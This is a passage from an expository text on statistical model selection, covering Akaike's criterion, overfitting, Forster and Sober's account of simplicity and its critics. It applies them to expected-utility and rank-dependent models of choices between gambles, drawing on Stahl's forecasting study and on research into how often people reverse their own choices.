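With normal data, the penalty is slightly too small at 25 observations and almost exact at 400. With Laplace data, the correction approaches 3.5 rather than 2 as the number of observations grows. The derivation above assumed that the variance of the estimate equals 1/J, which can fail if no setting of the parameters gives the true probabilities. Takeuchi's more general 1976 formula gives the correct 3.5. But to use it, the modeller must estimate how often extreme values occur, and with 25 observations Kitagawa's estimates of the correction averaged only 2.6.

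A similar failure can easily arise with choices. Suppose a person decides what to drink only every other time and repeats her last choice in between. Her ten choices in a context then contain only five decisions. The variance of the observed share of tea is twice what it would be if the choices were independent, as the model assumes, so each parameter gains a full unit on the old data and loses a full unit on new data. The right penalty is therefore 2 per parameter, and a modeller who uses 1 will tend to choose too fine a model.

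### Noise and the amount of data

In the first form of the theorem, the penalty 2kσ² depends on noise. If σ² is zero, the penalty is zero for every family. A person whose ratings contained no noise would give six points exactly on her true parabola, and the modeller could recover it from any three of them. An unnecessary parameter would do no harm, because a cubic fitted to the six points would have a coefficient of zero on its cubic term.

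In the second form, the penalty is still k, but less noise makes differences in fit larger. In the sugar example, with a standard deviation of 5 marks, the parabolas' log-likelihood on the old ratings is higher by an average of 0.7 units, which is less than their extra penalty of 1 unit. If the standard deviation were 1 mark, the average advantage would be 5.2 units.

The case for simplicity depends on noise, so it doesn't extend to errors that recur. McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, uses this distinction against philosophers who defend simple philosophical theories by pointing to science. McIntyre argues that when people's intuitions about philosophical cases are unreliable, the cause is typically systematic bias, which parsimony doesn't reduce. The same holds for preference surveys. If the wording of a question leads everyone to overstate their liking for the first option,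 new answers to that question will contain the same overstatement. Removing parameters from the model won't correct this error, and the modeller can't detect it from the model's predictive accuracy.

Simplicity also matters less as data accumulate, because a real difference in fit grows in proportion to N while the penalty stays at k. With 100 answers, the two extra parameters of RDEU have to improve the log-likelihood by 0.02 per answer. If one set of parameters were fitted to all 8,000 answers from Hey and Orme's first sitting, an improvement of 0.00025 per answer would be enough. The case for a coarse family therefore depends on data being scarce and doesn't require the world to be simple.

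### One model for two data sets, or two models

Forster and Sober apply the theorem to unification, the practice of explaining different sets of facts with one theory. They compare a single model of two data sets, which has four adjustable parameters, to a pair of separate models, which have five in total. The log-likelihoods of the separate models add up, and so do their parameter counts. The separate models may well fit better in total, but their estimated accuracy is higher only if their combined log-likelihood exceeds the single model's by more than one unit.

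A modeller faces a choice between these two options whenever they have data on the same person from two settings. Suppose she answers questions about gambles on two days. The prizes are £0, £10 and £30 on the first day, and £0, £10, £20 and £30 on the second. If the utilities of £0 and £30 are set to 0 and 1, a separate EU model for the first day has two parameters, the utility of £10 and the precision g. A separate model for the second day has three, because it also needs the utility of £20, so the two models have five parameters in total. The unified model also has a separate precision for each day, but it gives £10 the same utility on both, so it has four.

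The unified model is nested in the pair, so the pair cannot fit worse. If £10 has the same utility for her on both days, the pair fits better by half a unit on average, which is less than the one-unit penalty. If she values £10 very differently on the second day, perhaps because it looks small beside the £20 now available, the pair will fit better by much more than one unit, given enough answers.

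The unified model predicts better in the first case because it uses both days' answers to estimate one number, just as the coarse tea model used all 60 choices. Forster and Sober's reason for valuing unification therefore supports a unified theory only when the facts it connects share parameters, or have parameters whose difference is too small to estimate.

### Interactive, additive and single-cause models

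In their other main example, Forster and Sober consider an effect with two possible causes and compare three nested models. The interactive model allows the effect of one cause to depend on whether the other is present. The additive model gives each cause a fixed effect, and the single-cause model omits one cause.

In a preference model, the two causes become two attributes of an option. Suppose a person rates hotel rooms out of 100. Some have a sea view and some include breakfast, and she gives ten ratings to each of the four combinations. The interactive model has four parameters: a base rating, an amount for the view, an amount for breakfast, and a further amount that applies only when a room has both. Removing the last parameter gives the additive model, and removing the breakfast parameter as well leaves a model with only the base rating and the view.

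Suppose her average ratings are 41 for a plain room, 59 with a view, 52 with breakfast and 64 with both, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 marks. Breakfast seems to add 11 marks to a room without a view but only 5 to a room with one. A modeller could easily explain the difference, for instance by supposing that a guest with a sea view cares less about other comforts. The theorem gives the following scores, where a lower total is better.

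| Model | Parameters | Extra sum of squares compared with the interactive model | Penalty, 2kσ² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive | 4 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Additive | 3 | 90 | 600 | 690 |
| View only | 2 | 730 | 400 | 1,130 |

The additive model has the best estimated accuracy. Leaving out breakfast raises the sum of squares by 640 and reduces the penalty by only 200, so the model should include it. Adding the interaction lowers the sum of squares by only 90, which is less than the penalty for the extra parameter. A modeller should therefore predict that breakfast adds 8 marks to any room. The attributes may still interact, but forty ratings are too few to estimate an interaction of this size well enough to improve predictions.

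Interactions are generally harder to justify than separate effects. With ten ratings of each room and this amount of noise, including breakfast in an additive model improves predictions if its true effect is more than about 3.2 marks, but including an interaction improves them only if the true interaction is more than about 6.3 marks. The second threshold is twice the first because the breakfast effect is a difference between two averages of 20 ratings, whereas the interaction is a difference between two differences, each of which comes from averages of only ten. A modeller therefore needs four times as many ratings to justify an interaction as to justify a separate effect of the same size.

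The same test applies to the extra outcome that lets EU accommodate Allais's choices, "nothing, after turning down a certain million". By Akaike's theorem, it has to improve the log-likelihood by more than one unit to be worth adding. This limits Broome's principle, at least where the purpose is prediction, because the modeller should stop adding contexts when the next one no longer improves the fit by more than its penalty.

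### Prediction and accommodation

Many people think a theory deserves more credit for predicting an observation than for accommodating it, which means being built to fit an observation its author already had. The logical relation between theory and observation is the same in both cases, so philosophers have found it hard to say why the order of events should matter. Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

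The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* describes Hitchcock and Sober's main example, in which Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator end up with the same data. Penny forms her theory from the first part of the data and then accurately predicts the rest, while Annie forms hers after seeing all of it. Whether Penny's theory is likely to predict better in future depends on what else one knows. If the two theories are identical, or if one can calculate and compare their AIC scores, knowing how each theory was formed adds no further evidence. If one doesn't know what the theories are or how the two scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and there is no similar evidence about Annie. Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often real science resembles each case.

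Accommodation is sometimes entirely safe. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, quote Hitchcock and Sober's example of Marsha, who measures her desk, reads 150 centimetres on the tape and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She formed her hypothesis to fit the observation, but nobody would trust it less for that reason. Her model has only one adjustable parameter, the width, so there is little room for overfitting.

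Annie has an advantage even when both modellers use the same sensible family. Suppose both fit EU to a person's answers about gambles, but Penny uses 60 answers and keeps 40 for testing, while Annie uses all 100. Estimating three parameters from N answers causes an expected loss of 3/(2N) per new answer, which is 0.025 for Penny and 0.015 for Annie. Penny can remove the difference by refitting her model to all 100 answers after the test.

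Douglas and Magnus accept the link between prediction and overfitting but doubt that a formula can replace successful prediction. A modeller can't use Akaike's criterion to check whether the assumptions of his theorem hold. She also has to divide the possible curves into families before she can count parameters, which requires judgement about the subject. A successful prediction gives some independent assurance that the assumptions hold and that the families are well chosen. Douglas and Magnus agree that this assurance matters less as data accumulate and the pattern becomes familiar.

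Their objection is especially persuasive when the reported number of parameters doesn't reflect how the modeller found the model. Suppose Annie tries thirty formulas for weighting probabilities, each with one parameter, and reports only the one that fits best. Its AIC score includes a penalty of one unit for that parameter and none for the search. A reader who sees only the final score can't correct for the other twenty-nine formulas, but doesn't need to know about those formulas if the chosen one then predicts a new set of answers well.

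## Objections to Forster and Sober's account

Akaike's penalty depends on how many parameters a model leaves open, and the modeller decides which ones to leave open. Forster and Sober noticed that this creates a loophole in their own account and named it the sub-family problem.

### Parameters fixed after looking at the data

In the record of 60 drinks, the fine model scores −44.2 after its penalty of 6, and the coarse model scores −41.4. Suppose the modeller writes the six fitted probabilities, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, into the fine model as constants. The new family contains a single hypothesis with no adjustable parameters, so its penalty is zero. It scores −38.2, higher than both other models. This works on any data, so a modeller who applied Akaike's criterion mechanically could always justify the closest-fitting hypothesis available, which the penalty is meant to prevent.

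Forster and Sober answer that an estimate can be right on average even though the modeller knows it is wrong in this instance. In their example, someone weighs an object at 7 kg on a kitchen scale, tosses a coin, and adds 10 kg for heads or subtracts 10 kg for tails. These changes cancel over many repetitions, so the procedure is statistically unbiased. But anyone who saw the coin land heads knows that 17 kg is too high. Forster and Sober call such an estimate epistemically biased. The score of −38.2 has the same defect. On new records from the same person, the six constants would score −42.7 on average. They score about four and a half units better on this record because the modeller copied them from it.

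Forster and Sober's Error Theorem shows where the excess comes from. It divides the error of Akaike's estimate into a residual fitting error, a common error that is the same for every family, and a sub-family error. If each hypothesis is treated as a point in space, the sub-family error is the scalar product of two vectors, one from the truth to the hypothesis that best fits the data and the other from the truth to the most accurate member of the family. This product averages zero over many data sets if the modeller specified the family in advance, but if she copied the family from the best fit, the two vectors coincide and the product is large and positive. In the tea example, the constants differ from the true 0.6 by 0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.2, −0.1 and 0. The squares of these differences sum to 0.10, which multiplied by the curvature J = 41.7 gives 4.2 units, close to the actual excess.

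Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022) argue in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* that this answer is incomplete. Suppose a theory had supplied the six constants before anyone recorded a drink, and the best fit then matched them. The family would be just as small and just as close to the data, so Forster and Sober's argument seems to count against it too, even though its success would be impressive.

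To compare the two cases, Fatollahi and Alishahi simulated ten million data sets of 100 points each. They fitted a four-parameter cubic to each one, then froze the curve. The overestimate averaged 3.9991 units, or about one per parameter, so the frozen curve's whole advantage over the open family of cubics was spurious. They also tested one cubic that they had chosen in advance because it was close to the true curve. In the data sets where it nearly coincided with the best fit, it scored 3.2 units better than the open family, and only 0.4 of that was overestimate.

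Fatollahi and Alishahi conclude that a modeller should consider a family only if she has a reason for it that is independent of the current data. This rule also bars her from adding families without limit. If she treated every possible cubic as a separate family with no adjustable parameters, she would again select the best-fitting cubic.

The rule helps with a variant that André Kukla proposed in 1995. One can fix one coefficient of a parabola, leaving two adjustable, so that the best curve in the resulting family fits exactly as well as the best straight line. The two families then have the same fit and the same number of adjustable parameters. According to Larski's London School of Economics thesis on model selection, Forster replied that a family picked at random from those of Kukla's kind would predict worse than the lines on average. I. A. Kieseppä objected that this doesn't help if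 someone proposed the family before seeing the data. Under Fatollahi and Alishahi's rule, a person who had an independent reason to propose the family may use the lower parameter count.

The sub-family problem therefore rules out counting only the parameters still free in the final family, but it doesn't affect the theorem, which concerns families specified in advance. A modeller who takes β = 0.7 for RDEU from an earlier study of other people can leave β out of the count, but she has to include it if she chose 0.7 by trying values on the present answers.

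### Whether the count depends on the description

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain date and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". Scott DeVito argued in 1997 that Akaike's criterion favours the green hypothesis only because of the vocabulary we happen to use. The grue hypothesis needs an extra parameter, the date, when it is stated in English, but in a language whose basic words are "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", the green hypothesis needs that parameter instead.

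Larski describes Forster's 1999 reply, which is that the date 2100 is not adjustable in either language, so each hypothesis has k = 0 in both. If the date were adjustable, every future date would fit the data so far equally well. There would then be no best estimate for noise to distort, and the theorem would not apply. Forster accepts that the criterion gives no reason to prefer green to grue. Similarly, no record of past choices distinguishes "she likes tea" from "she likes tea until 2100 and coffee afterwards".

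DeVito's more general argument uses a change of coordinates that turns a family of parabolas into straight lines and a family of lines into parabolas. Forster replies that k strictly measures how much estimating the parameters adds to the expected error, and is only loosely the number of adjustable parameters in a formula. Redescribing the same hypotheses cannot change the amount of error that estimation adds.

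The hotel ratings provide a more practical example. In the additive model, breakfast adds the same number of marks to any room. If the modeller replaces the marks with their logarithms and again assumes that effects add up, breakfast multiplies the rating instead. Given the average ratings of the other three rooms, the first model predicts 70 marks for a room with both a view and breakfast, and the second predicts 75. The models are different families rather than two descriptions of one family, and each has three parameters whether the ratings are expressed in marks or logarithms.

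Forster's reply succeeds as a defence of the parameter count, but the count doesn't determine which three-parameter family the modeller should consider. Her choice between adding and multiplying the effects of attributes is an assumption about people, and she has to defend it on other grounds or compare how well the two versions predict the same ratings.

### A risk that more data do not remove

Suppose a person follows EU exactly apart from logistic noise, and the modeller compares EU with the five-parameter version of RDEU. In a large sample, the two extra parameters improve the log-likelihood by more than their penalty of 2 units with probability e⁻², or 13.5%. This probability is about the same for a thousand answers as for a million, because neither the gain from fitting noise nor the penalty grows with the number of answers. Statisticians call a criterion with this property inconsistent.

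Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, argues that Akaike's criterion does not explain how simplicity leads to the truth. Kelly's example is the easy problem of deciding how many of two means are zero. If both are zero, a modeller who uses the criterion does not converge on that answer, however many observations she collects.

The usual reply is that the criterion aims at prediction, and the predictive loss from the mistake shrinks as the number of answers grows. In the 13.5% of cases where the modeller wrongly chooses RDEU, the extra parameters have improved the fit by 3 units on average, and they will worsen predictions of an equal number of new answers by about 3 units. That is a loss of 0.03 per answer with 100 answers and 0.0004 with 8,000. The Bayesian information criterion has a penalty that grows with N, so the mistake eventually disappears, but a modeller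 who uses it is also slower to adopt RDEU for someone who does distort probabilities slightly. Forster (2002) concludes in *The new science of simplicity* that no criterion is best in all conditions. The Bayesian criterion predicts better if the extra complexity hardly reduces bias, and Akaike's does if the reduction in bias outweighs the added variance.

The reply is therefore adequate for forecasting choices, but it does not help a modeller who wants to report that a person distorts probabilities. Spanos (2010) objects that Akaike-type selection amounts to a series of statistical tests with no control over the probability of error. Here that probability is 13.5%. Reducing it to the customary limit of 5% would mean requiring an improvement of 3 units instead of 2.

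Spanos also objects that users of these criteria do not check whether their family of models describes the data adequately. Appealing to prediction does not answer this objection, because the penalty itself can be wrong. The correct penalty doubled for the person who repeated every other drink, so a modeller should look for such patterns before relying on the count.

### The dispute with Bayesians

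Forster and Sober's first complaint against Bayesians is that a special case can never be more probable than the family that contains it. EU is a special case of RDEU, so it could never be more probable than RDEU, whatever the data.

One Bayesian answer is to remove β = 1 from the larger family, RDEU, so that the two families no longer overlap and EU can be the more probable one. Forster and Sober object that this answers a different question, because scientists compare EU with RDEU itself. Fatollahi and Alishahi consider the objection fair and know of no fully satisfactory response. For preference models, however, the modeller is often interested in the new question, which is whether a person distorts probabilities at all. A more serious difficulty is that EU can be more probable only if the modeller gives some prior probability to β being exactly 1, and it is hard to believe that anyone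 weighs probabilities without any distortion.

Forster and Sober's other complaint concerns how Bayesians measure the support for a family. They average the likelihood over all its members, weighting each member by its prior probability. This penalises complexity automatically, because a large family has many members that fit badly. But the size of the penalty depends on the prior, and a prior that is even on one scale is uneven on another. For the record of 60 drinks, three seemingly neutral priors give these results:

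| Prior for each chance of tea | Average likelihood of coarse model divided by that of fine model |
|---|---|
| Even over probabilities from 0 to 1 | 10 |
| Even over log-odds from −3 to 3 | 24 |
| Even over log-odds from −5 to 5 | about 280 |

Kelly makes a similar point about Bayesian arguments that are meant to treat theories fairly. Suppose a simple theory can be true in one way and a complex theory in ten ways, and the modeller gives each theory a prior probability of one half. Each version of the complex theory then starts with a twentieth. If the data fit the simple theory and one version of the complex theory equally well, the simple theory ends up ten times as probable as that version, but only because of how the modeller divided the prior.

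In *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians* (2007), Dowe, Gardner and Oppy defend the Bayesian side and recommend a method called minimum message length. The modeller works out how long a coded message would have to be to convey the 60 choices. The first part of the message states a hypothesis, including its parameter values to a suitable precision, and is longer for hypotheses with a low prior probability. The second part encodes the choices on the assumption that the hypothesis is true. The modeller picks the hypothesis that gives the shortest total message. Stating six probabilities instead of one lengthens the first part, so it is worthwhile only if it shortens the second part by more. This also blocks the sub-family trick, because constants copied from the data still add to the length of the message.

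The method selects a particular hypothesis, so it doesn't need to compare the probabilities of nested families. In its strict form, the result also doesn't depend on whether the modeller writes the parameters as probabilities or as log-odds, as long as she keeps the same prior. The same is true of average likelihoods. The three figures in the table differ because they come from different priors. Bayesians can therefore answer the objection that their results depend on how the parameters are written, but they have to accept that the results depend on prior opinion.

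Dowe and colleagues also criticise Akaike's criterion, partly using the Neyman–Scott problem, in which the number of parameters grows with the data. Suppose many people each rate one cup of tea twice, and the modeller estimates an average for each person and one noise variance for everybody. As more people take part, the best-fitting variance approaches half its true value. Akaike's theorem assumes plenty of data for each parameter, so it may not apply to a survey that asks many people only a few questions each.

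For the tea drinker, all three priors and Akaike's criterion favour the coarse model, so the dispute makes no practical difference. If reasonable priors favoured different models, the modeller would have to conclude that the data are not enough to determine the granularity.

### Whether simplicity itself matters

Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, argues that the penalty stands in for background facts about how the data arose. Akaike's derivation starts from assumptions about sampling and noise, with no premise that nature is simple. The number of parameters appears only in the resulting formula, where readers naturally interpret its presence as a reward for simplicity. Norton therefore thinks Forster and Sober overreached when they extended the lesson of Akaike's result to the choice between Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy, which does not depend essentially on noise.

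According to Norton, the most powerful background assumption is that the true hypothesis belongs to the model. The theorem does not always need an assumption this strong. In the sugar example, the family of straight lines excludes the true curve, but the penalty of 2kσ² is still correct on average because the modeller has the right variance for the noise. Norton's main point still holds for preference models. If the person repeats every other drink, the right penalty for the fine tea model doubles even though the model has the same six parameters, so the difference comes entirely from facts about her behaviour.

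According to Belot's *Sober as a Judge*, Sober's *Ockham's Razors* (2015) gives two accounts of why parsimony matters. In some cases, the data are more probable under a simpler hypothesis. In others, the number of adjustable parameters helps to estimate predictive accuracy, which is the account Sober had developed earlier with Forster. Sober now concedes that Akaike's theorem alone does not justify using Akaike's criterion. An estimate that is correct on average can still vary too much to be useful, and further mathematical results would be needed to rule that out.

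Myrvold and Harper had raised the same worry in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference* (2002). They suggest that the variation in a model's score may typically be large compared with the differences between models' scores, though the criterion could still be worth using if it performs better on average than the alternatives. The problem is less serious when models are fitted to the same choices, because their scores share most of this variation.

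Belot thinks the concession leaves Sober with a dilemma. Cross-validation, in the version Belot discusses, leaves out one observation at a time and tests how well a model fitted to the rest predicts it. The method does not explicitly use the number of parameters, yet for a wide class of problems it selects the same models as Akaike's criterion when the data set is large enough. If the criterion's success with large data sets showed that parsimony is relevant to prediction, the equal success of cross-validation would show that parsimony is irrelevant.

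Belot's analogy is a rule that estimates a coin's bias but ignores every prime-numbered toss. The rule converges on the true bias and depends on the order of the tosses, but this does not prove that the order matters. Belot concludes that Sober must either accept that parsimony is both relevant and irrelevant or admit that nobody has shown that it is either.

The dilemma is a good reason not to treat Akaike's theorem as a general vindication of simplicity. It matters less to someone fitting a preference model, because both methods estimate how much a model's fit to the old data overstates its fit to new data, one by calculation and the other by trial. If the two methods disagree about a large set of choices, the modeller has reason to suspect one of the theorem's assumptions has failed.

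### Measurements that agree, and new kinds of choice

Myrvold and Harper also argue that empirical success requires more than predictive accuracy. One of their examples is Kepler's harmonic law, by which a planet's period is proportional to the 3/2 power of its distance from the sun. A quartic curve with five coefficients can fit the data for the six planets known in Kepler's time more closely than the law does. If all future data came from the same six planets, the quartic would have the higher predictive accuracy, but it would still be less reliable for a planet at any distance between theirs.

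According to Myrvold and Harper, the quartic has no parameters that measure a cause. Newton used Kepler's law to infer that the sun's pull weakens with the square of distance. Each planet's orbit then provides a separate estimate of the acceleration toward the sun at any chosen distance. At seven times the earth's distance, the six estimates agree to within 1%, ranging from 0.8055 to 0.8120 in units based on the earth's distance and the year. The quartic's coefficients only describe a curve, and there is no independent reason to expect their values.

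Forster and Sober's account of unification captures part of this idea, because a model that uses one parameter for two sets of data, instead of one for each, has a penalty one unit smaller. But the reduction is one unit however precisely the separate estimates agree, even though close agreement between precise measurements is much better evidence that the parameter describes something real than agreement between imprecise ones.

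A utility can meet or fail the same standard. If someone gives the popular answers to both of Allais's questions, her first answer implies under EU that her utility for $1 million is more than 10/11 of her utility for $5 million, and her second implies that it is less. These two measurements of the same quantity conflict, which is a reason to doubt that EU's utilities describe a stable feature of her preferences, even if EU predicts most of her other choices well.

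Agreement of this kind matters most when the modeller wants to predict choices unlike those in the data. Akaike's theorem covers only repetitions of the same experiment, as Forster himself has pointed out. Myrvold and Harper illustrate this limit with 100 noisy points scattered around the bell-shaped curve 10 exp(−x²), for x between −1 and 1. They fit combinations of sine and cosine waves, and a family with five parameters tends to do well in that range. But its waves repeat every 2 units, so the fitted curve has the same height at x = 2 as at x = 0, about 10, whereas the true height at x = 2 is 0.18.

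Utility curves can diverge in the same way. Suppose a modeller has a person's choices between gambles for £0, £10, £20 and £30, and considers two utility curves, each with one shape parameter. The first is a power function of the prize x, (x/30)^0.7, which keeps rising, while the second, 1.48(1 − exp(−0.0376x)), levels off.

| Prize | Utility, power curve | Utility, levelling curve |
|---|---|---|
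| £10 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| £20 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| £30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| £300 | 5.01 | 1.48 |

The curves have the same penalty and almost the same fit, since they differ by at most 0.03 at the original prizes. If the person is then offered £30 for certain or an even chance of £300, the gamble is worth 2.5 on the power curve and 0.74 on the levelling curve, while the certain £30 is worth 1 on both. The power curve therefore implies that she will usually gamble, and the levelling curve that she will usually take the £30. More answers about small prizes might eventually show which curve fits those prizes better, but that curve could still be wrong about £300, so the modeller has to ask about larger prizes to find out.

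## What choice experiments show about fine and coarse models

A modeller can fit several models to some of a person's choices in an experiment and check which best predicts the rest. Stahl did this with Hey and Orme's data and found that the best-fitting models made the worst predictions. For each of the 80 subjects, he fitted EU and three versions of RDEU to the first 50 choices of the first sitting, then used the fitted models to predict the next 50. The questions were all different, so a model couldn't predict the later choices by repeating earlier answers.

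### Fit and prediction on Hey and Orme's data

| Model | Parameters per person | Log-likelihood, first 50 choices | Log-likelihood, next 50 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 3 | −1,575.84 | −1,719.86 |
| RDEU, Quiggin's formula | 4 | −1,458.60 | −1,728.34 |
| RDEU, Tversky and Kahneman's formula | 4 | −1,438.50 | −1,844.27 |
| RDEU, two weighting parameters | 5 | −1,395.87 | −1,900.69 |

These totals cover 4,000 choices, for which coin-tossing would score −2,773. On the choices used for fitting, EU assigned the chosen option a geometric mean probability of 67%, and five-parameter RDEU assigned it 71%. On the next 50 choices, EU's figure fell to 65% and RDEU's to 62%.

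The two four-parameter versions differ only in how they weight probabilities. Quiggin's formula leaves a probability of one half unchanged, while Tversky and Kahneman's can change it. Quiggin's version predicted almost as well as EU, but Tversky and Kahneman's did worse than EU by 124 units, so the number of parameters alone doesn't explain how badly a model predicts.

Five-parameter RDEU fitted 38 of the 80 people significantly better than EU at the 5% level, and its total gain of 180 units exceeds Akaike's penalty of 160 for the extra parameters. Many researchers would have accepted the finer model because of this fit. Hey and Orme, who compared the models by significance tests and Akaike's criterion without holding any choices back, were more cautious and concluded that for many subjects the superiority of several of the finer models was not established.

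Overfitting could explain Stahl's result, but so could changes in people's preferences or habits during the sitting. A more detailed model of their early choices would then contain more that was no longer true. Stahl suggests that some subjects may have tried out rules of thumb for the first dozen questions before settling on a strategy. The parameters that best fitted the first 100 answers also differed significantly from those that best fitted the answers to the same questions a week later, so something changed between the two sittings as well.

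Stahl also measured how far each forecast fell short of the best fit that the same model could achieve on the last 50 choices. The total shortfall was 457 units for EU and 886 for five-parameter RDEU. The large-sample theory behind Akaike's criterion predicts an average shortfall of one unit per parameter for people with stable preferences, which gives totals of 240 for EU and 400 for RDEU. The actual figures are about twice as large. Either the subjects' preferences changed, or the theory is inaccurate with only 50 choices per person.

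### When the finer model is true

To separate these explanations, Stahl simulated people whose parameters stayed fixed. He took the EU parameters that best fitted each of the 80 subjects and used them to generate random answers to 25, 50, 100 or 200 of Hey and Orme's questions. He then fitted every model to these answers and compared the models' forecasts for 30 different questions from another experiment. Repeating this 200 times for each subject gave 16,000 data sets for each sample size. He also ran the same simulation with people who followed RDEU.

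The table shows five-parameter RDEU's log-likelihood on the 30 new choices minus EU's. A negative figure means EU predicted better.

| Choices used for fitting | EU generated the choices | RDEU generated the choices |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −18.76 | −13.18 |
| 50 | −3.56 | −1.70 |
| 100 | −0.66 | +0.62 |
| 200 | −0.21 | +1.05 |

Even when RDEU generated every choice, EU predicted better with 25 or 50 choices, and RDEU predicted better only with 100 or more. The possible loss from using RDEU is also much larger than the possible gain. After 25 choices, RDEU gave the chosen option a probability that was on average more than a third lower than EU's, while after 200 choices it was only about 4% higher.

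RDEU did badly because 25 or 50 choices are too few to estimate its extra parameters well. When EU generated the choices, the true value of β was 1, and the typical error in estimating it was 2.3 with 25 choices, 1.4 with 50 and 0.3 with 200. The utilities of the prizes were much easier to estimate.

Large-sample theory greatly underestimates the harm from overfitting when the sample is small. If EU is true, two unnecessary parameters should lower the log-likelihood by one unit over as many new choices as the modeller used for fitting. After fitting to 50 choices, the predicted loss over 30 new ones is therefore 0.6 units, but the simulated loss was 3.56. After fitting to 200, the predicted loss is 0.15 and the simulated loss was 0.21. The gap is probably larger in small samples because they often produce extreme estimates, which greatly lower the log-likelihood when a forecast is wrong.

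Over the real subjects' last 50 choices, RDEU, the finer model, lost to EU by 2.3 units per person. In the simulations, scaled up from 30 choices to 50, it lost by 5.9 units if EU was true and by 2.8 if RDEU was true. Overfitting alone would therefore have been enough to produce the result with real subjects, though they may also have changed during the sitting.

Stahl's log-likelihood figures do not support his conclusion that, at least for someone who thinks RDEU is no more likely to be true than EU, EU forecasts better at every sample size up to 200. With 100 choices, five-parameter RDEU has the better expected forecast for anyone who gives it a probability above 52%, and with 200 choices the threshold is 17%. For RDEU with Quiggin's formula, the thresholds are about 34% and 10%.

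With 200 choices, EU stays ahead only on the quadratic score, Stahl's measure of probability calibration. That score is a poorer guide than log-likelihood to how well a model predicts particular choices. The simulated RDEU followers may also make RDEU look more useful than it is. If Stahl took their parameters from fits to Hey and Orme's subjects, as he did for EU, those parameters contain estimation error, and the simulated followers probably distort probabilities more than real people do.

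Stahl published the study in 2018 in the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Economics*, with the same main conclusion that overfitting is likely to spoil forecasts at typical laboratory sample sizes. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Toolbox Model of Lottery Choices* (Stahl, 2018) reported a similar result for a different refinement, which mixes expected utility (EU) with simple rules of thumb. EU alone forecast better than the mixture on two sets of choices between gambles.

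*Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* seems to support the opposite conclusion. In its experiment, each subject made 100 choices, and the paper classifies most subjects as rank-dependent. But the questions were meant to stress-test EU, and classifying a person is a different task from forecasting her choices. In Stahl's simulations, 100 choices is also roughly where five-parameter RDEU starts to be worth using.

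The problem is hard to solve by collecting better data from each person. The most informative questions are those on which the person is nearly indifferent, but she has little reason to answer them carefully. In Hey and Orme's experiment, the two gambles differed in expected value by about £1.50 on average, and only one question in 100 counted for payment, so choosing the better gamble was worth about 1.5 pence. Stahl advises collecting at least 200 choices before fitting RDEU, though fatigue and changing preferences make that difficult.

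### How often people reverse their choices

The easiest way to measure the noise in people's choices is to ask them the same question again. Shubatt and Yang (2024) used repeated questions to measure noise in choices between gambles in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, with data from an experiment that Joshua Peterson and colleagues published in *Science* in 2021. People who saw the same question twice in a row changed their answer about 16% of the time when the comparison was easy and nearly 30% when it was hard. In Shubatt and Yang's own experiments on phone plans and delayed payments, the rate rose from about 5% for the easiest comparisons to 20% or more for the hardest.

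These reversal rates limit how many individual choices a model can predict. Suppose a person takes the option she generally prefers with probability p each time, independently of her earlier answer. If asked the same question twice, she changes her answer with probability 2p(1 − p). A reversal rate of 16% corresponds to a p of about 0.91, and a rate of 30% to about 0.82, so even a perfect model would predict at most about 91% or 82% of the choices correctly. The true limit is probably lower, because people can remember their earlier answer and repeat it, which reduces reversals.

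In *Over-precise Predictions Cannot Identify Good Choice Models* (Sifar and Srivastava, 2022), 58 participants chose between a gamble and a safe amount in 60 problems. Each person answered half of the problems twice, at least a week apart. The median consistency was 0.32 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For someone who gambles half the time, a kappa of 0.32 means giving the same answer in about 66% of cases.

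The share of people who took the gamble was much steadier than any one person's answers. Across the problems, the shares in the two sessions correlated at 0.85. Yet leading models have reached correlations of 0.92 to 0.95 in tournaments where researchers compete to predict such shares. Sifar and Srivastava argue that this precision is illusory, since the models match people's choices more closely than people match their own choices when asked again.

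They support the argument with a test across sessions. A logistic regression that had won an early tournament correlated at 0.93 with their data when fitted to the same data, but at only 0.84 or 0.87 when fitted to one session and tested on the other. Prospect theory's correlation fell in the same way, from 0.82 to 0.71 or 0.78. Some loss is mathematically unavoidable at high levels of fit. If two sessions correlate at 0.85 and a model correlates at 0.98 with one of them, its correlation with the other cannot exceed 0.94.

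The cross-session test is good evidence of overfitting, but a model can exceed the correlation of 0.85 between sessions without fitting noise. Suppose the share in each session is a stable tendency plus an independent chance deviation. The two sessions then differ because of both deviations, while a model that predicted the tendencies exactly would differ from each session only by that session's deviation. Its correlation with either session would be the square root of 0.85, or 0.92, so a tournament score of 0.92 doesn't by itself show that a model has fitted noise.

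The limit also depends on how many people answer. About 29 people answered each problem twice. If 34% of them reversed their answers and there was no general shift toward gambling or safety, the squared difference between the two sessions' shares would average 0.34/29, or 0.012. Sifar and Srivastava measured 0.0116, so individual reversals are enough to account for nearly all of the difference between the sessions. With 2,900 people and the same reversal rate, the average squared difference would be a hundred times smaller. A fine model therefore has much more to gain when it predicts averages over large groups, where most of the noise cancels, than when it predicts one person's choices, which remain noisy however many people take part.

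Sifar and Srivastava also fitted 16 models, from expected value to recent psychological theories, to data from the earlier tournament and tested them on their own participants. For the share of people who gambled, even expected value came close to the consistency between sessions, and later models barely improved on it. For individual choices, expected value and EU agreed with people little more than chance would. More complex theories such as prospect theory did considerably better but stayed well below a kappa of 0.32. This need not contradict Stahl's finding, because each model here had one set of parameters for everybody, so its extra parameters did not have to be estimated from one person's 50 choices.

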